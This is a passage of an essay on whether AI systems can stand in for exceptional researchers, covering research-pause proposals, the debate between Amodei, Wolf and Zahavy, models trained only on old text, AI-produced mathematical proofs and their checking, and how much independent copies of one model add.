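Scientists have agreed to limit their own research before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but doubts that competing companies will hold back as competing scientists did. Amodei reached a similar conclusion about his own industry and said only a law could ensure wide compliance.

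Even the voluntary part of Amodei's plan has run into difficulties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that outside evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. He also notes that Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

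Others want to go further, though they disagree about where to start. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation could come before an international agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research.

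A limit that covers only training might not last. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, after four years a developer could do as much with the permitted compute as with 64 times that amount today. Progress would probably be slower under a limit, because the largest gains, such as the Transformer's, grew with the size of the models. But governments can count chips in large data centres much more easily than they can monitor what a small group of researchers is thinking about. If one such group could make the next large advance, the agreement would also depend on that group's restraint.

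## Whether AI systems can take the place of exceptional researchers, 2024 to 2026

One way to avoid waiting for exceptional researchers would be to build AI systems that can do their work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

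Amodei started from a view close to the great-man account. He estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He expected such discoveries to come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. His reasons were that a tiny number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier.

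One of Amodei's examples, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, supports this less well than he suggests. He wrote that biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but didn't show that bacteria use them against viruses until 2007. Only about five years later, in 2012, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier reported how to aim the system's cutting enzyme at a chosen stretch of DNA, and Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania independently reported much the same thing within months.

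The repeated successes are better evidence, though successful scientists also keep the laboratories, students and grants that their first success brought them.

Amodei accepted that intelligence can't speed everything up. Cells need time to grow, clinical trials take years, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but little data for choosing between them. He expected intelligence to eventually overcome many of these limits, for instance through new experiments that don't need live animals. According to Fortune (2026), he thought in January 2026 that AI of this kind might be one to two years away.

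### Good students and new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied to Amodei in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He agreed that one or two big shifts a year account for most scientific progress, but he expected current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been an excellent student and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer any question an examiner set, but he rarely thought of one that wasn't already in a book. He saw the same weakness in AI models, which companies test on hard questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, contradicted nearly everything he had learned from, the equivalent of a model's training data.

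Wolf wrote in his essay that language models had not yet produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, a claim that is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. But he also predicted that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs, and said this wouldn't change his mind. For mathematics, he wanted to see a system open a new area of research by connecting unrelated fields.

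Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He separated induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from assumptions) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He thought language models were good at induction and quickly mastering deduction, but had no mechanism for the hardest kind of abduction. He used general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to find patterns in. According to The Decoder, he conceded that a model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

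The leap may not need a special mechanism. If William James was right that new ideas start as random guesses, a system that can make a million guesses and test them all might make the leap without anything we would call insight. This is more plausible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than for gravity in 1912, when the slow turning of Mercury's orbit was nearly the only relevant observation.

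### Training a model on 1911

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Demis Hassabis's proposed test, which is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as AGI. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) traces the remark to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, but Hassabis had used relativity as a benchmark before. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system could invent the game of Go rather than just play it.

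The cutoff date makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published his argument about free fall and predicted that gravity bends light. A system with access to those papers would start, as Hilbert did, with a problem Einstein had already posed. A 1906 cutoff would test whether the system could find the problem itself, which Wolf and Zahavy doubt.

Nobody seems to have run the full test, but several groups have trained "vintage" models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text published before 1931. It has 13 billion weights, less than a tenth of the size of GPT-3. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with about 7 billion weights, and another group's GPT-1900 has about 3 billion.

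These models are too weak for a failure to mean much. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few examples of computer programs, which nobody had written in 1930, and asked it for new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best result, it reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

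A larger model would need more old text, and old text is hard to use. Computers misread scanned pages so often that a model trained on the resulting text learned only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of compute. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Talkie was also trained mostly on English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German.

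Later knowledge also gets into the training text because libraries misdate books and publishers add modern introductions to old ones. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet talkie still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. It also picked up some modern habits when they taught it to hold a conversation, because they used a current Claude model to grade its answers.

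One partial check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. The 1913 model needed 1.24 bits to encode each byte of earlier text and 1.60 for later text, about 30% more. That suggests the model contains little information about what came afterwards. But a single leaked page on curved spacetime could ruin the test without noticeably changing the average number of bits per byte.

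Researchers can avoid relying on old text by disguising known discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues removed the technical terms from landmark results and gave them to current models as puzzles. This lets researchers test much stronger models, but a model may still recognise the answer, and whoever writes the puzzle has already decided which facts matter.

### Proofs, and who has checked them

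Mathematics has provided far more evidence than these tests. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of those papers.

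In 2026 AI systems started producing new proofs. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that about 10,000 cooperating agents worked on it, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it took 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, their work was equivalent to one agent running continuously for about 100 years.

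Lean confirms that the formal proof is sound, but someone still has to check that it proves the right thing. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

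On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems, although it left out results it considered minor. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

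Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of these main results had been written out in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be right or repairable and some to contain serious mistakes. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

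Another claim has been checked more closely. On 26 October, OpenAI published a claim that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics, is consistent enough to exist as a mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, chosen by OpenAI, accepted the result on 10 November after confirming that the Lean code states the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page explanation, which OpenAI had not released.

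The new proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was delayed more than 25 years because there were too few exceptional researchers like Balaban, and an AI system then took the place of the missing researchers. This is the best single case for Amodei's argument. But Witten sees no similar foundation for the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

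Excellent people had also worked on many of the October problems. The model solved 16 that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years without solving, so these are poor examples of problems that only needed someone to look at them.

Few people can use the proofs yet. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well a computer can approximate the answers to many hard problems. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this manuscript has a Lean certificate but that apparently almost no human had understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she found much of the manuscript unclear. A proof that nobody can follow may do as little for other mathematicians as Mendel's paper did for biologists before 1900.

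AI systems may not have to wait for people to catch up. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an October result that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes no more than about n^2.25 steps. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, which looks like one machine result building on another.

### Who chose the questions

These results don't directly answer Wolf, because people had posed the famous problems long before. People and AI divided the work clearly in an earlier physics result. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and his colleagues picked a problem they had failed to solve about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the work and writing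 the paper.

Strominger said that his team might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it, an unusually honest estimate of how long the discovery would have taken without AI. Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the paper would have been interesting even without the formula, and described a pattern so far in which people identify a problem and models simplify and generalise. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its description seems right.

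Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already do some of what Wolf said it couldn't, though posing a narrow technical question is a much smaller achievement than Copernicus's.

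The systems have also contradicted the experts. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with their size. OpenAI's model produced a disproof in October. Wolf had asked for systems that question claims in their training data. The model did so here, but someone other than the model had raised the question of whether the hypothesis was true.

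A new method would be a better answer to Wolf. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results share one framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional tables of numbers. If mathematicians find that the framework is new and useful elsewhere, it will come close to meeting Wolf's standard.

Physics has nothing comparable yet. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems that the AI had introduced, and that Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, called the paper a publicity stunt.

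### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Kirgis and co-authors tested two cases of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge work too harshly when it approaches their question differently. Still, we would expect this result if the agents had plenty of skill but too little research taste.

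Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the rise could partly reflect how those models grade. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the work included any idea that Anthropic's staff would have missed.

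AI seems to do much better when the question is clear. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 AI answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from start to finish, because interesting physics often begins with something confusing that nobody has defined.

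Sous's colleague Logan Wright lets Claude control the laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms. In one night, Claude can do work that would take a person a week. The atoms behave the same way as before, but work no longer has to stop while the experimenter sleeps. This gives some support to Amodei's view that AI can speed up experimental science too.

### Many copies of one mind

Amodei's country would consist of copies of one model, so a million of them may all fail at a problem for the same reason, whereas different people fail for different reasons.

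The case for putting several research groups on one hard problem depends on the groups succeeding or failing independently, but copies of a model may not do so. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the share it solves with more copies under three assumptions: every attempt is independent, the model can solve only 40% of problems and each attempt on those has a 50% chance of success, or all copies succeed and fail together.

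| Copies | Independent attempts | 40% of problems within reach | Copies succeed and fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 40% | 20% |

These numbers are made up, but the middle column is probably the most realistic. Extra copies help a lot at first and then stop helping, and the remaining problems need a different model or a different person.

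Studies suggest that language models can run out of new ideas early. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model produce 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were left. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies also give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

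Si and colleagues' reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea from either a person or the model. Ratings then fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and on several measures the model's ideas scored lower. Both studies used models that are at least two generations out of date, and newer ones may produce a wider range of ideas. A developer can also tell each copy of a model to try a different approach, or give it different papers to read.

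Repetition matters less where a computer can check the answers. If 95% of the attempts on a theorem are duplicates, the company wastes some computing but still gets the proof. In a field where each idea takes a researcher 100 hours to test, 4,000 ideas, only 200 of them distinct, are not much better than 200.

### When rival systems reach the same result

If rival systems often reach the same results, no single AI company is indispensable either. IO+ reports a small example in which the historian Mark Humphries asked two systems who had made an unsigned sketchbook of a journey from Montreal in 1808. GPT-6.2 Astra named a French aristocrat and located his travel journal. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man but did not find the journal. Humphries supplied the question in both cases, so the example shows parallel discovery only of the answer.

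People have also come close to the same results as AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result because they had heard rumours of an AI proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies it. If the accusation is true, the model's proof was not independent; otherwise, at least two serious attempts were under way, and the proof may have come only a little earlier than it would have without AI.

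The most important case so far is from 23 November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Computers can efficiently calculate the determinant of a table of numbers, and Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists for the permanent, which has an almost identical formula. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three separately written checking programs. According to Root.cz, the companies worked independently.

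That may be true, but publication on the same day doesn't establish it, since one company could have hurried after hearing about the other. OpenAI's October release also included a partial result on how much harder the permanent is to compute than the determinant, and Anthropic's system could have read it. If it did, Anthropic might have needed longer without that result, though nobody outside the two companies can say how much longer. Otherwise, the proof would have arrived on the same day without OpenAI.
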